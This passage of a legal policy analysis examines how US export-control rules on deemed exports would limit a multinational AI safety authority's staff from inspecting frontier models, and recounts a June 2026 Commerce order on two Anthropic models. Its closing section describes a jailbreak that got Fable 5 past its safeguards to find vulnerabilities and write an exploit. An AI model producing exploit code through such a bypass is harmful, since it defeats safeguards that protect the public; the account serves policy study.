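As a reading of the EAR, however, the argument fits badly with how BIS treats object code. Harvard Law Review points out that a skilled engineer can recover source code from object code, though the process is difficult and inefficient. BIS still excludes object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distilling a model shouldn't make a conversation with it a release.

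Distillation is arguably further from a release than reverse engineering is. Reverse engineering object code recovers something close to the original source code, which the rule protects. Distilling a model produces a different model that behaves similarly, while the original weights and training code remain secret.

Commerce can reply that the EAR expressly exclude object code but have no similar exclusion for a model's answers. It can also reply that distillation may do more damage, because it can give a rival much of the benefit of an expensive training run. But the present definition of a release depends on whether an inspection or exchange reveals technology, so the damage is a reason to change the law. The argument from damage is even weaker for overseers, since a lab can limit and record their queries.

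Commerce might have a stronger argument under a provision on software keys that dates from December 2024. Under § 734.19(b), a key that lets someone use a program needs the same authorisation as the program. The department could argue that the login for a hosted model is such a key, but it would then have to treat the model as software, and the exclusion for object code would apply. The argument might therefore stop the Briton from logging in from London but not from inside the lab.

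Ordinary remote use is probably not a release under the text of the regulations. That gives an authority little protection in the short term, because a lab that receives a letter will probably cut off access first and address the legal question later.

### Why the deepest access is the most exposed

The deemed-export rule is meant to stop foreigners from learning how to reproduce a technology, and overseers need much of the same knowledge for a different purpose. The more they can learn from a method of inspection about how the lab made the model, the more clearly that method counts as a release.

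Rozenshtein noticed a similar problem for labs. A control on weights would barely affect ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it would affect foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

Suppose BIS controlled a model's weights, source code and related know-how, and refused every licence. On the better reading of the rule, all ten of the authority's staff could prompt the model, but only the three Americans and the Indian permanent resident could study its internals. The other six could design an analysis, ask one of those four to run it on the weights, and receive a score, but they could not check the raw data for mistakes or notice anything the analysis was not designed to find.

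## Establishing each staff member's status: nationality, residence and employment

If the authority works in the United States, six of its ten technical staff are foreign persons under the EAR, and so is the authority itself. If it works in The Hague, the same six need a different kind of clearance, which can depend on both their nationality and how long they have worked there. In both places the authority needs personal information about its staff, but employment law may discourage it from acting on that information.

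### Who counts as a foreign person

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", such as a refugee or a person with asylum. Holding a visa makes no difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, list tourists, students and diplomats among the people the deemed export rule covers, so diplomatic status would not exempt an overseer either.

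The definition also covers any company or group that is neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there, and it expressly includes international organisations and foreign governments. ECRA, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, uses the same words, so only Congress can change the statutory definition. BIS can, however, exempt such bodies from particular licence requirements.

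A safety authority created by treaty is therefore a foreign person even if its offices are in Washington. The lab can show a controlled file to one of the authority's American staff without making an export, but copying the file to the authority's own server may release it to a foreign person. It is also unclear which country that release would go to, because § 734.13 assigns the country by citizenship or permanent residency and an organisation has neither. The founding states could probably avoid the problem by incorporating the authority as a US non-profit, but it would then exist under the host state's law.

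### The latest citizenship, or all of them

For a deemed export, the EAR count only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs give the example of an Indian citizen who settles permanently in the United Kingdom. Releases to that person count as exports to the United Kingdom, even while the person is visiting the United States. In another of the Bureau's examples, a Chinese citizen who later becomes a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.

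Under this rule the authority's French-Iranian staff member counts as French, but would count as Iranian if the Iranian citizenship were more recent. The Chinese engineer could become British for export purposes by becoming a permanent resident of Britain, even while keeping a Chinese passport. If someone's status is uncertain, for instance because of possible links to a missile programme, the FAQs advise exporters to ask BIS, which looks at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

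The State Department's arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are stricter, and they matter to overseers because a model under test might produce controlled weapons information. Releasing that information to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to every country where the person "has held or holds citizenship or holds permanent residency", according to the May 2025 text on CustomsMobile. A release to the French-Iranian would therefore be an export to Iran as well as France.

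The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* adds that the State Department also considers country of birth, although the regulation mentions only citizenship and residency. The department has proposed to stop counting former citizenships. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this proposal as part of a long shift towards considering people's current connections. The change would help someone who had given up an Iranian passport, but not the authority's dual national, who still has one.

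The ITAR set a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that labs may have to keep these staff out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the model for other work.

### The same ten people in The Hague

Suppose the authority moves to The Hague and a US lab sends it controlled technology. None of the ten is Dutch, so showing the technology to any of the six foreign persons would be a deemed reexport to that person's country. The three Americans and the Indian permanent resident would still not be foreign persons, though a permanent resident who settles abroad can lose that status.

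Section 734.20 of the EAR lists releases that do not count as deemed reexports. Every route in it requires the authority itself to be authorised first, whether by a licence, by a licence exception or because the item needs no licence. If BIS refuses to let the technology go to the authority, it makes no difference how trustworthy the staff are. Once the authority is authorised, it can use one of three routes for each person:

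- **By country.** The authority may show the item to someone if the United States would allow its export to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residency under a licence exception or without a licence. There is no employment test.
- **For nationals of close partners.** The person must be a "permanent and regular employee" and a national exclusively of countries in Country Group A:5. The release must take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
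- **For other nationals.** The person must be a permanent and regular employee, and the authority must have effective procedures against diversion. It also needs a further safeguard, such as a security clearance from the host government or screening for "substantive contacts".

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Country Groups* place Britain, Japan, France and Canada in A:5. Brazil is not in A:5, and Iran and China are in D:5, the arms-embargo group. The British and Japanese staff members therefore qualify as A:5 nationals if they have no other nationality and meet the employment test. The French-Iranian staff member does not qualify, because "exclusively" rules out anyone who is also Iranian, even though the rule on latest citizenship treats this person as French.

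The Brazilian, the Chinese engineer and the French-Iranian would normally need a Dutch security clearance or screening for substantive contacts with D:5 countries. Such contacts include:

- regular travel to those countries
- recent or continuing contact with their nationals
- business relationships, a home or a salary there
- continued demonstrated allegiance to them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states in the regulation that nationality alone does not prohibit access. But BIS presumes that anyone with substantive contacts poses a risk of diversion, unless it decides otherwise. A Chinese engineer who calls relatives in China every week and visits them every year would probably count as having substantive contacts. Under a literal reading, a Brazilian who shares an office with that engineer would too, because the Brazilian has continuing contact with a Chinese national. BIS might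 never apply the test that way, but a multinational authority should ask BIS before relying on it.

A Dutch clearance would avoid the contacts test, at least on the wording of § 734.20. An international body that uses screening must also give its screening records to BIS on request for law enforcement, but such bodies usually insist that their files are immune from national authorities.

| Staff member | Release by a lab in the United States | Release by an authorised authority in The Hague |
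|---|---|---|
| Three US citizens | Not a deemed export | Not a deemed reexport |
| Indian citizen with US permanent residence | Not a deemed export | Not a deemed reexport while that status lasts |
| Briton | Export to the United Kingdom | Passes as an A:5 national |
| Japanese citizen | Export to Japan | Passes as an A:5 national |
| Brazilian | Export to Brazil | Needs clearance or contact screening |
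| Chinese citizen | Export to China | Needs clearance or contact screening, which is likely to raise a presumption of risk |
| French-Iranian | Export to France | Needs clearance or contact screening, unless the item could go to France without a licence application |
| Canadian secondee | Export to Canada | Passes only if the item could go to Canada without a licence application |

An authority in The Hague could thus show controlled technology to its Chinese engineer without a separate licence, provided the engineer had a Dutch clearance and the authority's own licence did not forbid it. A lab in California could not, because § 734.20 covers only releases by entities outside the United States. Moving abroad makes the rules for individual staff more flexible, but BIS must first agree to let the technology leave the United States. For a frontier model's weights, that permission may be harder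 to get than a licence for an individual employee.

### The trouble with a six-month secondee

The Canadian's six-month secondment is too short to meet § 734.20's definition of a permanent employee, which requires at least a year's employment. Contract staff can also qualify, but only if they have a long-term relationship with the organisation, work full time and exclusively for it under its direction, and sign a nondisclosure certification. Six months hardly counts as long-term. The Canadian otherwise looks like the easiest of the six to approve, with a single nationality and a government closely allied to the United States. A two-year secondment would be safer, though BIS might still question whether an official paid by Ottawa works exclusively for the authority.

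The Canadian secondee can still qualify by country. If BIS put a model's weights in the 0Y521 holding category, which exempts Canada, and gave the authority a license to receive them, the secondee could see them from the first day. The Japanese colleague would have to meet the employment test.

The secondee's home employer can also affect whether a licence is needed. The FAQs discuss an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, which names organisations that face special licence requirements. Because the organisation still employs that person, BIS treats a release to them as a release to the organisation and requires a licence, even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one. In a separate example, a release to a former employee of such an organisation needs a licence only if the technology would need one for India.

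By that reasoning, showing a model to the Canadian official could amount to showing it to the Canadian government. BIS is unlikely to object to that, but showing it to an engineer on leave from a listed Chinese laboratory would be a serious problem. The authority could require recruits employed by such a laboratory to resign from it before they start.

The same logic does not appear to cover the three Americans, even though their employer is a foreign person, because section 734.18 excludes transfers between people in the United States when the recipient is not a foreign person. To be safe, the lab could have the Americans read controlled files on its own machines and take no copies back to the authority.

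### Equal treatment at work

US employment law generally forbids the simplest solution, which is to hire only people who need no licence. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that employers generally may not choose staff by citizenship, immigration status or national origin. Neither the EAR nor the ITAR contains hiring requirements, so an employer cannot use them to justify reserving a job for US citizens. An employer may check whether a worker needs export authorisation only if the job involves controlled items, and should keep the check separate from the form that verifies permission to work. A lab has to follow these rules even if the authority has immunity from them.

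In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX for refusing to consider refugees and people with asylum. The department said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export controls allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The case ended without settling whether SpaceX's claim was correct. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reports that the department dropped the suit in 2025, after SpaceX won an injunction by arguing that the system of judges hearing it was probably unconstitutional. In another case, General Motors agreed to stop making permanent residents show foreign passports as a condition of employment, according to the National Law Review.

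Both cases concerned people who are not foreign persons and need no export licence. The EAR take their category of protected individuals from the same anti-discrimination statute, and the statute's ban on citizenship discrimination mainly protects people in that category. The ban therefore helps the Indian permanent resident much more than a Briton on a temporary visa. It also does not require a lab to apply for a licence so that the Briton can do the job.

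The penalties also give labs a reason to be overcautious. *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026) reports that civil fines under the EAR can reach $374,000 or more per violation, and that wilful violations can lead to up to 20 years in prison. Employers who sponsor a worker for an H-1B visa must also certify whether the job will require an export licence, so they have to consider nationality before the worker starts.

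The arms rules caused a similar conflict in Canada and Australia. Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third-Country National Employees at Non-U.S. Companies* explains that the State Department required US companies to identify the nationality and country of birth of foreign partners' employees who might see defence data. In Canada, workers at defence contractors brought human-rights complaints after losing assignments because of their origins. Australian contractors asked equal-opportunity tribunals to exempt them from discrimination law so that they could assign staff by nationality.

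In 2011, partly in response to complaints from allied employers, the State Department relaxed its rules on dual and third-country nationals, having concluded that they posed little threat to US security. It introduced an exemption that lets foreign employers rely on a host-government clearance or screening for substantive contacts. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls* notes that the exemption also provides for international organisations. BIS put similar tests into § 734.20 in 2016, so an authority in The Hague would benefit from them.

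International bodies, unlike private firms, also have an obligation to recruit from many countries. The UN Charter directs the United Nations to recruit "on as wide a geographical basis as possible", and governments that fund a safety authority would probably expect something similar. If the authority gave its most sensitive posts only to Americans and A:5 nationals, Brazil and China would be paying for inspections that their citizens could not carry out. If it recruited widely without securing access for everyone it hired, some of its inspectors could do little of their work.

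### How well nationality predicts risk

Export officials have practical reasons to use nationality. Checking a passport is easier than establishing a person's loyalties. Governments can also prosecute or reward their own citizens, or pressure them through relatives at home. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens to assist intelligence work. Even an honest engineer may be unable to refuse, so evidence that most foreign researchers are loyal to their employers does not resolve this concern.

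Nationality is nevertheless a crude measure. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, was an American. The rules also classify the same person differently without any change in that person's conduct. The French-Iranian overseer counts as French under the main rule in the EAR, fails the A:5 test because of their Iranian citizenship, and counts as both French and Iranian when receiving arms data under the ITAR.

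Country groups also reflect relations between governments. BIS added the United Arab Emirates to A:5 on 10 July 2026, citing close military and commercial ties (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, Federal Register, 2026). As § 734.20 is worded, an Emirati employee in The Hague who needed clearance or contact screening on 9 July could qualify as an A:5 national the next day.

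Just Security argues that a person's contacts and conduct should generally decide access. It cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so a broad exclusion would deprive the country of much of its expertise. It proposes stricter checks for people with deeper access. Most employees would only have their status checked and their names screened against government lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous knowledge would also have their contacts reviewed, and the few who could move raw weights would face the strictest vetting. Almost everyone on a safety authority's technical staff would fall into one of the two stricter groups.

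The proposal would be fairer to individuals, but Just Security gives no data on whether such screening catches more leaks than nationality rules do. Screening can also be hard to carry out. A California law lets job candidates request a copy of certain background reports, and one counter-espionage specialist told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests that the federal government could do the sensitive part of the screening and give labs only a recommendation.

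The Commerce Department has already decided access by employer. Its June 2026 order on two Anthropic models could shut out even staff in allied countries such as Canada and Britain, DW reported. Later that month, according to Mayer Brown, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and those of "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for one of the models. A government could similarly exempt the staff of a safety authority it trusted.

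Screening for contacts also suits overseers less well than lab employees. A lab wants its engineers to keep its secrets from foreign governments, but an authority's member governments expect its staff to tell them whether a model is safe. An official seconded from the Chinese government and still on its payroll would have substantive contacts by definition, even if China had joined the authority on condition that it could send someone.

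## Applying for a licence and working under its conditions

If BIS controls a model, a US lab needs a licence before it shows the weights, source code or training methods to any of the authority's six foreign overseers, unless a licence exception applies. BIS has approved most deemed-export applications, including many for Chinese and Iranian nationals. The wait is a bigger obstacle than the risk of refusal, because BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025 and a lab may release a model sooner than that.

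### What the lab files

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, which sets out the EAR's rules on applications, requires the applicant for an export licence to be the exporter and to be in the United States. In a deemed export, the exporter is the lab, because it decides whether to release the technology. Neither the Briton nor the authority can apply in its place, so a lab that would rather not have inspectors can decline to apply. An authority in The Hague would depend less on the lab, because the foreign party to a reexport may apply for a licence itself.

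The lab files online and must name every party to the transaction. If an applicant is unsure whether someone counts as a party, BIS advises listing them and explaining their role, so the lab should name the authority as well as the overseer. The lab also describes the overseer's background, including nationality, immigration status, education and past employers, and explains how it will keep the overseer away from other controlled material.

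The technology is harder to describe in a licence application for an overseer than in one for an ordinary employee. A lab can say that a new engineer will work on one part of the training code, but an inspector may not know in advance which files an investigation will require. If the application is too narrow, the licence won't cover files the inspector turns out to need, but requesting access to everything gives officials more reasons to object.

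If the lab first asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to classify its material, the answer may come too late. BIS took 201 days on average to answer a classification request in fiscal year 2023, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. The lab can also ask whether BIS is likely to grant a licence, but a favourable reply isn't binding.

### Who reviews the application

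A licensing officer at BIS checks the names, the classification, the stated use and whether the recipient may receive the item. The officer also considers any advice from BIS's enforcement staff and consults other departments before a senior colleague signs off. *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott, 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's Inspector General, examined 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. None of the 76 approvals broke the rules. The audit tested whether officers had followed the procedure, not whether the approvals were wise.

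The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may all review an application. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* sets out the legal time limits. BIS has nine days for its initial review, and the other departments then have 30 days to make a recommendation. BIS must resolve the application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The count of days pauses only in a few circumstances, such as when BIS is waiting for the applicant to answer a question.

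If the departments disagree, the case moves up through these bodies until one of them settles it:

1. The Operating Committee, made up of officials from the four departments, whose chair decides.
2. The Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, which votes.
3. The Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level.
4. The president.

In fiscal 2023 the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, about one application in 60, and 45 of those went on to the assistant secretaries. An application to let a Chinese citizen study the weights of a frontier model could easily be escalated in this way. Neither the lab nor the authority has a vote at any stage.

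BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists the reasons for a return. One is that a licence exception already covers the release, so the lab doesn't need a licence to give the overseer access. If BIS returns the application for a reason such as missing documents, the lab has to apply again and the wait starts over.

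### How often BIS approves

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed 37,943 applications of all kinds in fiscal 2023. It approved 85 percent, returned 13 percent and denied 2 percent. Deemed exports are a small part of this work. The BIS *Analysis of U.S. Trade with India, 2022* reports 1,457 applications for deemed exports and reexports worldwide in 2022, up from 924 the year before.

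No single source gives recent results for every nationality in the example. The table combines reports on India, Japan and Britain from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) with the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The report on Britain is *Analysis of U.S. Trade with the United Kingdom, 2022*. The 2021 figures come from *What Are Deemed Exports*, a draft article by the freight firm Cargo Export USA, which credits them to BIS. They deserve some caution, although the article's figure for India matches BIS's own.

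| Nationality | Deemed-export results |
|---|---|
| Chinese | 3 of 482 denied in 2020; 281 approved in 2021 |
| Iranian | 182 approved in 2021 |
| Indian | 102 of 112 approved in 2022, with 1 denied and 9 returned |
| French | 22 approved in 2021 |
| British | 24 of 25 approved in 2022, with 1 returned |
| Japanese | All 16 approved in 2019 |
| Brazilian | 6 approved in 2021 |
| Canadian | 5 approved in 2021 |

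Chinese and Iranian nationals received more approvals than any other nationality, partly because more technology needs a licence for their countries. Chinese nationals have therefore not been refused automatically. But these approvals were for technology that was older and mostly less sensitive than a frontier model, and they predate the present administration, which has criticised its predecessor for approving too much.

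Approval rates are also an unreliable guide to a new applicant's chances. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* warns that the rate depends on whether returned applications are counted. Excluding them raises the fiscal 2023 rate from 85 percent to 98 percent. Companies also rarely apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse, so the figures may leave out the hardest cases.

Even with a high approval rate, a team may have at least one member who is not approved at the first attempt. If each of the six overseers had a 91 percent chance of approval, the rate for Indian nationals in 2022, and the decisions were independent, the chance that all six would be approved at the first attempt would be 0.91^6, or about 57 percent.

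### How long BIS takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 26 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*, and 38 days in fiscal 2023. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, when BIS processed only about 30,500 applications. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* notes that the average is still well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed the work. A Bloomberg analysis, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, found that BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a fall of 19 percent.

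Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS surveyed 31 companies, most of them in the chip industry, between January and March 2026. Of those that answered the question, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and some complained of particularly long delays for deemed exports. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports on a July survey of 31 companies by the US-China Business Council. About a third cited delays in deemed-export licences, and 31 percent had a licence application of some type pending for one to two years.

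Both surveys are small, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to respond. Many of the respondents also sell to China, which lengthens reviews. But the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so a case that has been pending for 18 months doesn't raise the average until BIS closes it. Reviews for a sensitive new technology will probably take longer than 62 days.

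### Six applications and a release in 60 days

Suppose that 60 days before the planned release of a model, BIS sends the lab a letter requiring a licence for all foreign nationals. The lab applies for licences for all six foreign overseers the same day. If each application takes the 2025 average of 62 days, the licences arrive two days after the release. Until then, only four of the ten staff can examine the model's internals.

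Waits for a licence differ by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security took an average of 22 days to process applications involving Britain in 2022, and it reports an average of 13 days for Japan in 2019. Applications involving China averaged 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with 40 days for all applications, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China*.

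These figures cover all kinds of exports and come from years when licences were processed faster, but they allow a rough estimate. The overall average has risen from 40 days to 62, so multiplying the British and Chinese figures by 62/40 brings them up to date. For Japan, the nearest earlier average is 23 days, in fiscal 2020, so the multiplier is 62/23. The table uses the Briton's estimate for the Canadian, on the assumption that both would wait equally long, and the overall average for the Brazilian and the French-Iranian.

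| Overseer | Estimated decision | Compared with the release on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Briton | Day 34 | 26 days before |
| Canadian secondee | Day 34 | 26 days before |
| Japanese citizen | Day 35 | 25 days before |
| Brazilian | Day 62 | 2 days after |
| French-Iranian | Day 62, or later if officials ask about ties to Iran | At least 2 days after |
| Chinese citizen | Day 119 | 59 days after |

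By these estimates, seven of the ten overseers could inspect the model before its release, but the three newly cleared ones would have less than four weeks to do so.

There is some evidence that even the allies' waits would be longer. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that chip licences for countries such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025. In the CSIS survey, the seven companies for which China was not a primary market reported a median wait of 135 days. With a 135-day wait, none of the six would see the model before its release, and the Canadian would have less than seven weeks of a six-month secondment left.

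The lab could start earlier by applying for a licence when the authority hires someone, and by describing a family of models instead of one. That would help only if BIS already controlled the technology. When BIS imposes a control by letter, the lab can't have applied in advance, because no licence was required before the letter.

### What the conditions do to an inspector's work

BIS usually attaches conditions to a deemed-export licence. It may require a technology control plan that includes a log of who opens which files. The licence covers only the technology and purpose in the application, so permission to study one model may not extend to its successor. A licence normally lasts four years, but BIS can set a shorter term. It can also change, suspend or revoke the licence without notice.

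Some of these conditions suit employees better than overseers. An employee has little reason to object if the lab records every file they open, but if it records an inspector's files, the lab can tell what the inspection is about, perhaps before the authority has decided whether to raise a concern. The authority could ask for a separate compliance officer to keep the records without giving the lab's research managers access.

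A licence also doesn't let the recipient pass the technology on. Suppose the Briton discovers that a flaw in the training method taught the model to hide its mistakes. The Briton can tell the authority's member governments that the model hides mistakes, because that finding reveals no technology. But explaining the training method to officials in London or to an unlicensed Brazilian colleague could require another authorisation.

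The conditions can also be hard to renegotiate. In June 2025 GAO recommended that BIS consult the other reviewing departments before changing a licence's conditions. That would protect those departments' interests, but an authority seeking wider access might then have to satisfy all of them.

### How well BIS checks

The government has limited ways to tell whether labs follow these conditions. GAO auditors found in 2002 that the Commerce Department put security conditions on almost all deemed-export licences but didn't regularly visit companies to check compliance.

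More recent evidence comes from the chip industry. BIS exempted deemed exports from its October 2022 chip controls, citing the value of foreign talent, and relied partly on companies to track what their foreign employees could see. In a 2024 audit, Scott found that BIS had no programme to assess whether the companies' safeguards worked. BIS agreed that it should do more and planned further outreach to companies. The audit concerned technology that needed no licence, so it is only indirect evidence about licence conditions, but a lab would use much the same safeguards in both cases.

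BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 foreign countries in fiscal 2025, nearly all of them after a shipment had arrived. These checks can establish whether a machine is where the buyer said it would be, but they are little use for finding out what an overseer in California has read.

Weak monitoring can count against overseers when they apply for a licence, even though it means small breaches would probably go unnoticed. Officials who can't check a lab's safeguards have good reason to refuse the most sensitive applications. An oversight authority would have a better case if it offered BIS independent audits of its own access.

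### Penalties and two cases

The civil fine of about $374,000 per violation can rise to twice the value of the transaction, and BIS doesn't have to prove intent. For a wilful violation, ECRA allows a criminal fine of up to $1 million as well as prison. BIS can also bar a convicted company from applying for licences for up to ten years, which could hurt a lab with many foreign researchers more than a fine would.

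The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reports that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. That case concerned equipment exported to a company on the Entity List, not a foreign national's access to files in the United States.

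Penalties for deemed exports alone can be far smaller. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian company that makes equipment for producing hard disks, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle charges that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee. BIS alleged that Intevac kept releasing the technology after it had realised it needed a licence and applied for one. A lab with six applications pending would therefore have to block the overseers' access to the controlled files while it waited.

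Individuals who break export rules can go to prison. In 2009 a court sentenced John Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor, to four years for violating the stricter arms rules. Among other violations, he had let graduate students from China and Iran work with restricted data from a US Air Force drone project.

### Why a lab may refuse more than it must

A lab that wrongly grants access risks a penalty, while wrongly refusing it mostly harms the authority. Suppose the lab is 95 percent sure that its ordinary training logs are uncontrolled, and each of the six overseers wants to read 100 of them. If BIS counted all 600 readings as violations, the fines could reach $374,000 each, or about $224 million in total. A 5 percent chance of that total is an expected fine of about $11 million. Judging by the Intevac settlement, BIS would probably ask for much less, but a cautious lawyer could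 still advise the lab to withhold the logs.

Companies already behave cautiously. In the CSIS survey, 20 percent said they were restructuring their operations to avoid items under certain control-list entries. General Motors' passport checks on permanent residents were another example. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) reports that licensing delays have made it difficult to bring on foreign employees. None of this evidence comes from inspections of AI labs, but a lab would face the same incentives.

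The easiest precaution for a lab is to suspend all six overseers' accounts until their licences arrive, even though this also blocks uses that probably need no licence, such as prompting the model. Sorting permitted uses from forbidden ones takes time, and an engineer might disclose controlled information in a meeting. The lab could reduce this problem by classifying its files before the overseers start work. If a control were then imposed, the lab would have to lock only the folders it covered.

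## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use its two newest AI models. The requirement took effect at once and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign, it switched both models off for all of them. The department lifted the requirement after 18 days. If a lab hosting the ten-person safety authority had received the same order, six of the ten would have lost all access to the models that evening.

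### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use its models for cyber defence.

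The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He set no end date and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

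The words "foreign person" matter because the EAR do not count US permanent residents as foreign persons. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", and Fortune (2026) wrote that it applied to the company's "non-citizen employees". A lab that followed either description could have locked out the authority's Indian permanent resident by mistake.

Lutnick relaxed the requirement in a second letter on 26 June and the department removed it four days later.

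| Date | Days since the first letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | 0 | Every foreign person needs a licence; Anthropic disables the model for all customers | The same |
| 26 June | 14 | No change | Licence requirement ends for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | 18 | Commerce lifts the requirement | Commerce lifts the requirement |
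| 1 July | 19 | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Approved US organisations have access; Anthropic is still negotiating with the government over foreign partners |

Published accounts disagree about these intervals. Mayer Brown put the two letters one week apart, but they were two weeks apart. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned two weeks after the controls began. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) gives 18 days, which matches the dates of the order.

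The second letter covered more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government thus released the version with fewer safeguards first, probably because Anthropic could give it to a short list of known users. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

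Foreign partners had to wait for access even after the controls ended. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, says the company was still coordinating with the government on when Glasswing's international members could have Mythos 5 back. An overseer could likewise be kept waiting when no rule bars access, because the lab still wants the government's agreement before granting it.

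### Two accounts of the flaw

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was and how Anthropic had responded.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, he said the administration had asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

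Officials also gave reasons other than the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote of a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor reported that the US was concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, a reason that would have applied even if Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak quickly.

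Anthropic described a much less serious problem. On 12 June the company said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the errors. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it disclosed that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them.

By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the same exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. If those results are right, Chinese military intelligence did not need Fable 5 to do anything described in Amazon's report.

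Anthropic had a lot to lose and ran these tests itself, but it named the models and described the tasks, while the government published no technical evidence. Some outsiders also sided with Anthropic. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research told Fortune that it was not geared towards offensive purposes, and Dawn reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

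The government's best argument is the risk of another jailbreak. Beneath its safeguards, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic also accepts that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. These are good reasons to worry about the safeguards but weaker reasons to bar only foreigners, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

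It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to act. A person close to the company told Reuters, whose report Dawn carried, that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

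### Whether the law supported a worldwide ban

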